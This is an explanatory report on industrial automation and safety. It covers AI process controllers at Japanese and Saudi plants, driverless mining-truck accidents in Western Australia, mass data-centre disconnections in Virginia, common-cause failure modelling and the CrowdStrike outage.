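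Yokogawa (2023) reports that steam use fell by 40 per cent compared with manual control. A footnote explains that the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of what the tower uses. If it were a quarter, the saving would be 10 per cent of the tower's steam. The comparison is also with an earlier period, when the supply of waste heat, for instance, may have differed. This makes it weaker evidence than the Trane trial, which used alternate days. The drop is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain.

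Yokogawa also says that the same control model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, which would be good evidence of robustness. But according to its interview with the plant's staff, a new version of the model started running in April 2022, after such a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the modified plant needed a new version of the model.

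### Several controllers in one gas unit

The oil company Aramco processes natural gas at its Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Raw gas often contains carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is highly toxic. In a typical acid-gas removal unit, the gas rises through a column while a solution of chemicals called amines flows down and absorbs both compounds. Steam then heats the solution in a second column until it releases them, and pumps return the solution to the first column.

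Yokogawa (2025) announced that "multiple" FKDPP agents now control this unit directly, but did not say how many. Like the one at Yokkaichi, these agents are learned controllers and do not use language models. Yokogawa again trained them on a simulator and evaluated them before using them in the plant. It then introduced them to one part of the unit after another, in three phases, until they controlled the core process. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the plant's safety and interlock functions remained fully intact.

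According to Yokogawa, the unit uses 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, and operators intervene much less often. It calls these initial results and says a detailed evaluation is under way. The announcement gives no baseline period, so it is unclear whether the comparison accounts for changes in the weather or the gas.

The amine and steam savings may also be largely the same saving, since a unit that circulates less amine has less liquid to heat. Circulating less could reduce the unit's spare capacity. If the incoming gas suddenly contained more hydrogen sulphide, a smaller flow of amine would absorb less of it until the agents raised the flow, though they may do that faster than an operator would. The savings figures do not show how much spare capacity the unit lost, if any.

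Engineer Live writes that the agents work "without predefined models" and can adapt to situations that their training did not explicitly include. Yokogawa says only that its AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". The phrase "without predefined models" also needs qualification, because although the algorithm isn't given equations for the plant, it learns on a simulator, which is itself a model. Amine solutions can foam, for instance, and an agent trained on a simulator that represents foaming badly could learn the wrong response to it.

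Using several agents adds a further problem, because each one changes the conditions under which the others work. The number of pairs that could affect each other is

n(n − 1)/2

where n is the number of agents. Two agents form one pair, five form 10, ten form 45 and twenty form 190.

In a hypothetical example, one agent controls the flow of amine and another controls the steam that heats it. The gas is clean, so the first agent reduces the flow. Less liquid now reaches the second column, so the second agent cuts the steam, but slightly too much. The amine comes back still carrying some acid gas and absorbs less, so the first agent raises the flow again. The extra liquid cools the second column, and the second agent raises the steam. The cycle then repeats, and the unit never settles even though each agent's response is sensible on its own.

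The formula counts possible interactions, and nobody has reported a failure caused by one at Fadhili. The count is also a crude measure of risk, because many pairs of agents hardly affect each other and some problems involve three or more agents. Ordinary controllers interact too. A plant with 100 PID loops has 4,950 pairs, which engineers manage by separating fast loops from slow ones and matching each valve to the variable it affects most. They have decades of experience doing this with PID loops but very little with learned policies.

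Yokogawa describes its agents as coordinated but does not explain how. Training them together on one simulator would help if the simulator accurately represents the connections between them. The phased rollout also helps, because adding a sixth agent to five creates only five new pairs to watch. If the unit starts to oscillate soon after, the engineers know to check those pairs first.

Yokogawa also sells FKDPP as a product. Since 2023, customers have been able to use its *AI Control Learning Service* to train their own controllers, which can either operate equipment directly or choose setpoints for PID loops. According to the product page, training may not produce the best possible controller, and performance depends on the quality of the customer's data. In November 2026, Yokogawa (2026) announced a version of CENTUM, its main control system for large plants, that supports AI control and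 includes AI functions as standard. The software is becoming easier to buy, but the people running the Yokkaichi project chose to include six months of human review, which another buyer could skip.

### "Never the only safety barrier"

Sakura summed up the approach at Yokkaichi by saying that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Process engineers use a standard method called layer-of-protection analysis to estimate how much protection the other barriers provide. They estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed.

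The figures below are illustrative and do not come from ENEOS Materials. The controller lets the level rise dangerously once in 10 years. An alarm then sounds, and the operator fails to respond correctly one time in 10. If the operator fails, a safety instrumented system should shut the process down, but it fails one time in 100.

| Situation | Calculation | Accidents per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|
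| All layers are independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| The AI and the alarm share a faulty sensor | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| The safety system shares it too | 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 0.1 | 10 years |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. An alarm that relies on the same faulty sensor as the controller adds no protection, as in the earlier tank example, even though it is still counted as one of the plant's three layers.

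These figures follow common practice. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system has dangerous failures less often than about once every 11 years. The alarm figure is the one HSE assumes for well-designed systems. A safety system that fails one time in 100 is on the border between the two lowest of the standard's four reliability grades.

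The limit on ordinary control systems would prevent a plant owner from using a learned controller's good performance to claim that it fails only once in 50 years, if the controller does not itself meet the standard's requirements. The experience so far would not support the claim either. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, four years without one show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.75 a year, or one failure every 16 months. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 years would take about 30 years without a failure, or three years at ten similar towers.

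The last two rows of the table are worst cases, in which every control failure comes from the shared sensor. If only one in five does, sharing the sensor with the alarm raises the accident rate from 0.0001 to 0.00028 a year, nearly three times as high. Sharing it with the safety system as well raises the rate to about 0.02, or 200 times the original. Giving the safety system its own sensor therefore reduces the accident rate far more than improving the controller. An AI that failed half as often as the one it replaced would only halve the rate.

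Sensor problems are a recognised difficulty in this field, and *Reinforcement Learning-based Process Control Under Sensory Uncertainty* (Dogru, 2023) is a doctoral thesis about them. Layers can also share a power supply or a technician who miscalibrates two instruments in the same way. Yokogawa's accounts of Yokkaichi and Fadhili show that the alarms and interlocks stayed in place, but they do not identify the sensors those layers use, and the calculation depends heavily on that.

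Handing control to an AI can make a plant's safety analysis out of date even if the interlocks stay the same. Engineers chose the interlock limits for the way people ran the plant. If an optimiser holds the process closer to a limit to save steam, or moves two valves at once in a way no operator did, the plant may need its protective layers more often than the analysis assumed. Engineers can correct for this by redoing the analysis when the AI takes over and whenever its operating range grows.

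### Operators who no longer practise

One plant employee told Yokogawa that there was little to worry about, since they could stop the AI and return to normal operation. But normal operation meant adjusting these two valves by hand, because the automatic controllers had never been able to control them. The fallback at Yokkaichi therefore depends on the operators' skill, which can fade without practice, whereas Google's cooling plants can fall back on software.

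In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people to handle whatever the designers cannot automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. People's attention slips within about half an hour when they watch a screen on which almost nothing happens. Their manual skills also decline without use, even though taking over usually requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong.

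Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant have skills from running it by hand that their successors will lack. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely get to practise manual control.

The tower fits this description closely. The AI makes 96 rounds of adjustments a day, so over four years operators have missed roughly 140,000 rounds of practice. Anyone who joined the team after 2022 may have little experience of the task. JSR's head of production technology cited ageing skilled staff and a shortage of replacements as reasons for adopting such technology. The AI relieves that shortage, but it also means that fewer people learn what the retiring operators knew.

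This could weaken one of the protective layers. The alarm in the calculation above is useful only if the operator knows what to do when it sounds. If lack of practice made operators fail one time in two instead of one time in ten, the accident rate would rise fivefold, from 0.0001 to 0.0005 a year, even if the equipment stayed as reliable as before.

Manual control also had risks. Two valves, each adjusted 96 times a day, require about 70,000 adjustments a year. If an operator got one in a thousand wrong, there would be 70 mistakes a year, although most would probably be small and corrected at the next round. Chemical Processing notes that the results of manual control varied with the operator's expertise. Yokogawa says that the AI prevents human errors and reduces stress, and FDMA expects similar benefits from the ENEOS Corporation system. None of them gives error counts from before and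 after, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Under automation, operators therefore make fewer small mistakes, but they are out of practice on the few occasions when they have to take over. This trade-off is probably worthwhile at Yokkaichi, because the tower changes slowly and operators can adjust it cautiously while they regain their feel for it, or shut it down if they have to. It is less attractive when an operator has two minutes to act, or when several agents hand back their controls at once.

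Plants can also help operators keep their skills. Yokkaichi already has a simulator of the tower, which operators could use to practise rare failures as well as routine adjustments. They could also run the real tower by hand for one shift a month. This would use some extra steam, but it would show whether manual control still works as a fallback before anyone needs it.

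## Driverless trucks in open-pit mines

Driverless haul trucks move around a site that people also use, whereas the learned controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili adjust valves on fixed equipment. The trucks carry ore and waste rock out of open-pit mines on dirt roads that change as the pit grows. One of the larger models, Komatsu's 930E, can carry 290 tonnes.

These trucks run mostly on rules that engineers wrote, not on AI that learned from data. They are relevant here because mines have used them for almost two decades, long enough for a regulator to investigate several accidents. In most of those accidents, the trucks seem to have followed their instructions correctly in conditions nobody had planned for. A controller that learned from data could fail in the same way.

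### From five trucks to more than five thousand

Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, began testing driverless trucks at a Chilean copper mine in 2005 and put the first commercial fleet to work in January 2008, according to Mining Weekly (2018). Later in 2008, the mining company Rio Tinto began using five driverless trucks at West Angelas, an iron-ore mine in Western Australia. iTnews' *Rio Tinto prepares mine for driverless trucks* reports that these carried only waste rock and covered about 570,000 kilometres in 897 days. In 2012, Rio Tinto moved them to another mine to haul ore. By the end of 2017, it had 95 driverless trucks, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Komatsu autonomous trucks 'increase productivity by 34 percent' at Rio Tinto*.

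The counts below all come from the analytics company GlobalData. S&P Global (2023) and Mining Technology published the earlier counts, and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) gives the latest.

| Date | World | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | nearly 1,600 | not given | 975 |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 927 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,024 |
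| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | not given |

In 2025, Mining Technology forecast that the number of driverless mining trucks worldwide would reach about 5,000 by the end of 2030. The total passed that figure more than four years early. Almost all the recent growth was in China, and the count in the rest of the world rose by only about 100 trucks in the year to July 2026. The 2026 total also includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, some of which may still have drivers.

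Figures from just three suppliers add up to more than GlobalData's total for the whole world. The Chinese supplier CiDi has shipped more than 1,900 trucks, according to *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026). Eacon says that more than 3,100 trucks use its technology, and Komatsu has put 1,000 trucks of its largest class into service (Komatsu, 2026). Some of these trucks may have been retired or may not have started work yet, or GlobalData may have missed some.

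Mining Technology counted 360 driverless trucks at BHP and 305 at Rio Tinto in July 2025, and 420 at a single Chinese coal mine. The owner of the Roy Hill mine in Western Australia has converted 78 trucks to driverless operation. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* reports that these trucks took more than three years to move their first 100 million tonnes and five months to move the most recent 100 million.

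### How the trucks find their way

The mine makes a digital map of the pit and uses it to define courses along the haul roads, through the junctions and to the loading and dumping points. A central controller directs the trucks along these courses, as Constructionsales describes, and each truck follows its course by satellite positioning. Rio Tinto's trucks also carry radar and laser sensors that can detect obstacles. According to iTnews, the trucks receive the position, speed and direction of every other vehicle in the pit, with or without a driver, and adjust their own speed accordingly.

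Staffed vehicles working near driverless trucks need equipment that reports their position. The control system projects a "safety bubble" around each staffed vehicle, and driverless trucks stop rather than enter it. A screen in the cab can show the driver the trucks' planned paths, and lights on each truck show what mode it is in. The system depends on a wireless network, and a truck that loses its connection stops.

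The courses, the bubbles and the stopping rules are fixed. Recognising obstacles is the task most likely to use machine learning, at least in newer trucks. UA.News' *SANY deploys 60 autonomous electric dump trucks at Tibet mine* mentions machine learning and "adaptive vehicle control" in Eacon's system but does not specify what they do.

The truck steers, accelerates and brakes without anyone's approval, but the control room and the central software determine where each truck in the fleet goes. They rely on the map being accurate, the network working and the road being in the expected condition.

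### A junction that existed only in the software

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision in which the map and the ground did not match. (WorkSafe WA is Western Australia's mine-safety regulator. The report names neither the mine nor the date, but its number places its publication between April 2015 and April 2016.)

During a night shift, a control-room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at a junction and drive round a loop to position it under an excavator's bucket. The junction and the loop were in the control system, but nobody had put up signs, marked the junction on the ground or told the drivers about it. A staffed water cart, which sprays the roads to keep dust down, was coming the other way. Its driver realised too late that the truck would turn across the road, and tried to get out of the way. The truck detected the cart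 but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not avoid hitting it. The cart's driver had minor injuries.

WorkSafe WA found that the mine had poor procedures for planning roads in the control system and assigning trucks to them. It did not list a truck malfunction among the causes. The truck followed its assigned route, and its obstacle detection worked, but too late to prevent the collision. If the cart was also travelling at 40 km/h, they were approaching each other at about 22 metres per second.

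The cart had a screen that showed the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was heading. A screen is fairly weak protection for someone driving a heavy vehicle at night. Alarms can also go unnoticed. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 240* found that a proximity alarm sounded in a staffed haul truck for nine seconds before it hit a staffed grader, but the truck's driver did not hear the alarm over the radios.

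People also misjudge each other without automation. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 214* (2015) describes supervisors who saw an empty truck leave a single-lane area, assumed the way was clear, and drove in. A loaded truck hit them on their way out. Automation adds a new way to make this mistake. On an ordinary mine road, a driver can usually see where another vehicle could turn, but with driverless trucks, the control room can create a junction without changing how the road looks.

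### Rain on a haul road

On 16 March 2019, two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine, also in Western Australia, as a storm crossed the site. An unloaded truck lost its grip and slid into the path of a loaded one, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. Mining Technology gives their speeds as 14 and 27 km/h. Nobody was nearby. BHP blamed the weather. The regulator noted that no speed restriction had been in force and issued BHP an improvement notice, a formal order to correct a problem.

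The state's current traffic code, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), from the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, contains a formula that shows how much the road surface matters. The distance a truck needs to stop, in metres, is

SSD = (Rt + Bt)V / 3.6 + V² / (254(d + 0.01g))

where V is the speed in km/h, Rt the driver's reaction time in seconds and Bt the time the brakes take to engage fully. The friction factor d measures the road's grip, and g is the slope in per cent, which is negative when the truck is going downhill. The code suggests a friction factor of 0.47 for a good, dry road. The table assumes a speed of 40 km/h and a total delay of two seconds, and uses 0.20 as an illustrative value for a slippery road.

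| Road | Distance covered while braking (m) | Total stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, level | 13.4 | 35.6 |
| Dry, 10 per cent downhill | 17.0 | 39.2 |
| Slippery, level | 31.5 | 53.7 |
| Slippery, 10 per cent downhill | 63.0 | 85.2 |

Software can react faster than a driver, but this shortens only the distance the truck travels before it starts braking. Cutting the delay from two seconds to one saves 11 metres, while the slippery surface adds 18 metres on level ground and 46 on the slope. On a dry, level road, a truck travelling at 14 km/h can brake to a stop in less than two metres, so the unloaded truck at Jimblebar must have had very little grip or have been going faster before it slid.

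The truck had no instruction to slow down before it slid, so it was probably driving as designed. A driver might have seen the rain coming or felt the wheels begin to slip. Control-room staff have fewer such cues, and the regulator pointed out that some of them work in Perth, roughly 1,000 kilometres away. In a statement quoted by Fully Loaded, the regulator stressed that someone has to verify local conditions. A control room can slow every truck at once, which is quicker than getting thirty drivers to do it, but a person or a rain or wheel-slip sensor has to trigger the command.

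Roads can also become slippery without rain. The 2026 code warns that water carts can make bends and ramps very slippery, and tells their operators to spray in patches. For driverless trucks, it lists overwatered roads as a specific risk that can lead to emergency braking and loss of control.

### Lost connections

On 11 February 2019, a month before the Jimblebar collision, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine reversed at low speed into another that was parked, according to AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*. Nobody was hurt. Mining.com's *Not so autonomous* attributed the collision to a Wi-Fi outage. Fortescue's chief executive said the crash was "not the result of any failure of the autonomous system" (Burton, 2019, *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*).

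Both accounts could be true if Fortescue did not count the network as part of the autonomous system, though that would be a rather narrow definition, since the trucks depend on the network to work together. The regulator also investigated but does not seem to have published a finding, so the cause remains unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the truck behaved as designed. A truck that loses its connection should stop, so the fact that this one kept moving would suggest a fault, unless another vehicle or piece of equipment had lost contact instead.

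WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a later, much better documented near miss. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. The mine sent two workers to drive them away. Staff believed that none of the trucks in the area could resume driving by themselves, so they also began deactivating vehicles that had lost contact.

But the two trucks had never lost their connection. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the safety bubble around those vehicles kept the trucks from moving. As the workers were about to board, someone deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles. Its bubble disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off to carry out their last command. One worker got into the cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

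The trucks followed their rules at each step, stopping when they should have, waiting while the bubble was there, and giving a warning before moving. They were in "exception" mode, in which a truck can restart by itself, not "suspended" mode. The lights on the trucks showed this, but the workers did not check them. WorkSafe WA lists earlier communication problems among the likely contributing causes because they may have made the workers less alert to the danger. A gap in the trucks' design also meant that they failed to detect that people were about to board.

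Stopping is a good fallback for a truck, and a better one than many chemical processes have. It protects other vehicles, but it also brings people to the truck, and they need to know why it stopped. A truck that has lost its connection will stay where it is until someone intervenes, but it looks much like one that is waiting for another vehicle and may start at any moment.

### Western Australia's code of practice

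Western Australia already had a code for this kind of work, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), which the then Department of Mines and Petroleum developed with mine operators and equipment manufacturers. The department announced it as the first of its kind in the world in *Autonomous safety code a world first* (2015). Mine operators do not have to follow every recommendation, but they have to reach an equivalent standard of safety, and courts can use the code as evidence of what an operator should have known.

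Under the code, a driverless operation should be at least as safe as one with drivers, even after it loses communications. Mines should keep driverless trucks apart from people and staffed vehicles where possible, control who enters the autonomous area, and design systems that fail to a safe state. They should also formally manage changes, including those to software, roads and working practices.

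The code lists most of the problems described above as possible risks. They include skidding, lost communications, restarting a truck remotely without knowing what is around it, and failing to turn a "virtual intersection" into a real one on the ground, which closely matches the water-cart collision. Listing these risks did not prevent all of them, since the skid at Jimblebar and the near miss with the two workers both came after the code.

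After the Jimblebar collision, Mining Technology pointed out that the code had only a general line about suspending work in bad weather. The code also excludes remote operations centres, although people there may have to decide when trucks should slow down. The 2026 traffic code calls for written procedures for heavy rain, lightning and fog, which can include lower speeds, closed areas and inspections before a road reopens. It also requires mines to set separation distances for the worst case, such as a fully loaded truck with bald tyres going downhill on a wet road.

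The 2015 code's guidance on reporting has a different weakness. Most of the incidents it treats as specific to driverless equipment involve a machine that doesn't follow instructions, for instance by failing to stop on command or leaving its permitted area. The truck that hit the water cart was following its instructions. The code covers collisions and near misses separately, so such events can still be reported. But a mine that looked mainly for trucks that don't follow instructions could miss the warning signs of the accidents that have happened, such as a junction without signs or a worker approaching a truck that is in the wrong mode.

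### What the injury record can show

Driverless trucks remove the risk that a crash will hurt the truck's own driver. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 230* describes a driver who failed to follow a slight bend while hauling waste rock. The truck drifted left, mounted the rock bank at the edge of the road and rolled over, with no sign of braking. The driver fell from the cab and died. A driverless truck might also leave the road, but nobody would be in it. The Jimblebar collision would have put two drivers at risk if the trucks had been staffed.

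The published figures support this advantage only loosely. In a 2018 press release carried by Mining Magazine, Rio Tinto said its driverless trucks had moved more than a billion tonnes since 2008 with no injuries attributed to them, but it gave no injury rate for its staffed trucks. Fortescue said in 2019 that its driverless trucks had "safely" travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres. If that means nobody was hurt, it shows with 95 per cent confidence that the injury rate was below about one per 8 million kilometres. Judging how large an improvement that is would require the injury rate for staffed trucks on similar roads.

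Even a good comparison of injuries would not show which trucks drive better. If driverless and staffed trucks collided equally often, the driverless ones would still injure fewer people, because most of their collisions would involve no one. Comparing the driving would require the number of collisions per kilometre, including those that only damage equipment, and neither company's statement gives that rate.

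The roads would also have to be similar. A mine that introduces driverless trucks may build separate roads for light vehicles and restrict who can enter the area, and both changes would make staffed trucks safer too. Comparing accidents per truck would also be misleading. Rio Tinto estimated that each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a staffed one in 2017, so it had more time in which an accident could happen.

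The case for removing drivers is still strong even if the software drives no better than people, but it depends on how many people continue to work around the trucks. Water-cart drivers, surveyors and maintenance crews could face more danger even while the mine's total injuries fall. To detect this, a mine would have to count injuries and near misses per hour that people spend inside the autonomous area, separately from those among truck drivers.

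### The people who remain

Some mines are also trying to reduce that number. Komatsu now offers driverless water trucks, partly to keep staffed vehicles away from the haul trucks. With a driverless water truck, there would have been no driver in the water cart during the collision, though a driverless truck can also overwater a road. At the Yimin coal mine in China, 100 electric trucks have no cabs, according to SlashGear's *These AI-Driven Trucks Are Doing A Lot More Than Just Moving Coal*.

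Other machines still work alongside people. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) covers a May 2019 accident at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, in which a semi-autonomous bulldozer hit a staffed excavator. The impact pushed the excavator along and trapped its driver, who was unhurt. Mining Monthly's *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision* reports that the mine added proximity alarms, automatic stops, and portable stop devices for people on foot.

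Such a device could be especially useful around trucks without cabs. In its report on the 2021 near miss, WorkSafe WA recommends that mines consider moving stopped trucks by remote control, which would keep most workers away from them. But someone will still have to approach a truck that has broken down. In 2021, one worker regained control by getting into the cab, so a worker beside a truck without one would need another way to stop it.

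## The loss of 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load in Virginia

On the evening of 10 July 2024, dozens of data centres in northern Virginia disconnected from the power grid, most of them at the same moment, and switched to their own backup power. Together they had been using about 1,500 megawatts. The equipment followed fixed rules that engineers had set in advance, with no AI involved in the decision. Many separately owned controllers applied the same rule to the same signal, which could also happen if many plants used one AI model.

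### Six faults in 82 seconds

The most detailed account is the *Incident Review* published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main power grids.

At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Reuters (2025) identified the line as Dominion Energy's Ox-Possum line, near Fairfax. Circuit breakers cut the line off within a fraction of a second, as they should. They then closed again automatically to test whether the fault had gone, because many faults are brief, such as a branch touching a wire. But this fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit. The controls made three attempts at each end of the line, and each short circuit cut the local voltage to between 25 and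 40 per cent of normal.

| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first dip | Length (milliseconds) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | One end tries again |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | The other end tries again |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | The first end's last attempt |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | The other end's last attempt |

The six dips lasted about a third of a second in total. Data centres protect their computers from such dips with uninterruptible power supplies. Most types switch to batteries within milliseconds and return to the grid once the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and someone typically has to switch them back by hand.

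NERC learned from the data centres' owners that some sites also count voltage dips. If these sites detect too many within a set period, typically three in one minute, they switch to backup power and stay on it until a person reconnects them to the grid. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid, and it did not return for hours.

The result depended heavily on the settings. The typical rule happened to match the timing of the line's reconnection attempts closely. No one-minute period contained more than four dips, so a rule that required five in a minute would not have disconnected anything. Neither would a rule that required three dips within ten seconds. These alternative settings might be worse for a data centre's cooling equipment, which is also sensitive to voltage.

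Accounts of the event often give the number of data centres as 60. That figure seems to come from *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a NERC presentation that lists about 60 "load points" at 25 to 30 substations, each of which lost between 2 and 85 megawatts. A load point is not necessarily a whole data centre, and *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts the number of data centres at about 70.

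A grid has to keep generation and demand in balance. The loss of load left too much generation, so the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal because less power was flowing through the lines. Operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC concluded that neither rise threatened reliability, but pointed out that grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of so much demand. It also warned that a large load can cause trouble if too much of it reconnects at once.

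### A larger repeat in 2026

On 17 February 2025, another line fault in Virginia caused about 40 data centres to disconnect, and the grid again lost about 1,500 megawatts of load. The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 a.m. and that 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load then disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 per cent of demand on its system. That total is slightly less than the sum of the two losses, perhaps because some load had already returned. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes.

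Engineers disagree about what went wrong. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said after the 2026 event that the data centres are too sensitive to voltage and disconnect too early. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues that the 2024 event happened because nobody had coordinated two protection schemes, the utility's reconnection attempts and the data centres' counting rule. Both may be right about the event they describe. In 2024, most of the lost load stayed disconnected only after the third voltage dip, whereas in 2026 almost 3,000 megawatts disconnected after what seems to have been a single fault.

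### What NERC has asked for

NERC's 2025 review recommended that grid companies obtain models of how large loads respond to disturbances, consider those loads when they set up automatic reconnection, and agree with large customers on how fast their load may return. But NERC's standards did not cover data centres, and grid companies often knew little about them. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC later evaluated about 33,000 megawatts of operating data-centre load, and that grid models could not predict how 77 per cent of it would behave in a disturbance.

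In May 2026, NERC issued a highest-level alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), with seven actions for grid companies, including collecting data centres' protection settings, installing fault recorders and testing new sites. Companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to take the actions. One suggested test raises and lowers the voltage by 10 per cent while the computers are running. That test would probably not have revealed the counting rule, because the dips in 2024 were at least 60 per cent deep and the rule took effect only at the third dip. Collecting the settings would be much more likely to reveal such a rule.

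Binding rules are now close. Six days before the July event, the US energy regulator, FERC, gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to file its first standards (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The August drafts would require owners to share their trip settings, record disturbances and follow grid operators' instructions (Meier, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Update*). Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that the standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

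The standards would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. In 2024, the average loss per load point was about 25 megawatts. The threshold may therefore leave out many similar sites, although one site can have several load points.

The first standards also do not specify what voltage dips a data centre must withstand without disconnecting from the grid, known as ride-through. PJM expects NERC to address this in 2027. Texas's ride-through rules took effect earlier, on 1 August 2026, according to POWER Magazine. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM filed its own proposal with FERC in November.

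Savalia acknowledges that ride-through lets disturbances reach further into a building, that some changes would take years, and that some existing equipment cannot do it at all. He still thinks the industry should accept it, partly because data centres that drop off the grid without warning will struggle to sell grid operators demand reductions on request.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

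A common-cause failure is a set of failures that share one cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that such failures can defeat redundancy, which means installing spare equipment in case one unit fails. One example is the faulty sensor shared by a controller and its alarm in the earlier calculation for a chemical plant.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to estimate the effect. It divides each unit's probability of failure, Q, into a part that affects only that unit and a part that affects every unit in the group. The fraction β is the shared part. For three units, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

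P = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

Suppose a plant has three cooling pumps, any one of which can cool it, and each fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.000001. If 10 per cent of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, the probability that this cause disables all three is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, which makes losing all the pumps about a thousand times as likely.

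| Shared fraction β | All of three pumps fail | All of six pumps fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 |
| 1 per cent | about 0.0001 | about 0.0001 |
| 10 per cent | about 0.001 | about 0.001 |
| 100 per cent | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Three extra pumps help a great deal if failures are independent, but hardly at all if even 1 per cent of failures have a shared cause. The plant would gain more from making the pumps less alike, for instance by buying them from different manufacturers or giving them separate power supplies.

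The model is crude because, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it assumes that every unit in the group fails whenever the shared cause occurs. The analyst also has to decide which units belong to the group. According to a report from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the units in such a group are usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Virginia's data centres had the same purpose and were in the same area, and Savalia writes that the industry copied its designs from one campus to the next.

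The same arithmetic shows why a grid operator should care about β, even though data centres are not spares for one another. In an invented example, 60 data centres use 25 megawatts each, and each disconnects from the grid on 1 per cent of days. The average loss is 15 megawatts a day whatever β is, but β affects how often many sites disconnect together. If the sites act independently, even ten disconnecting on the same day would be extraordinarily rare. If 10 per cent of the disconnections have a shared cause, all 60 sites disconnect together about once every three years, and the grid loses 1,500 megawatts of load.

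### The CrowdStrike update

Nine days after the 2024 event in Virginia, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a common-cause failure on a far larger scale. Like the Virginia event, it involved neither AI nor an attacker. The update was for CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which monitors computers for signs of attack, and it made more than 8 million Windows systems crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Falcon also contains AI models, but CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a separate set of detection rules.

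In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule that could check 21 values describing activity on a computer, but the code that supplied those values provided only 20. This did no harm for months because every test and early rule accepted any 21st value, so the software never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular 21st value. The software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the rule because the tool was also written for 21 values.

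The change was authorised and routine. CrowdStrike classed it as configuration data, not code, and did not release it in stages. For the machines that received the file, β was close to 1, so a spare server helped little if it and the main server both ran Falcon. About 99 per cent of the Windows machines were back online ten days later.

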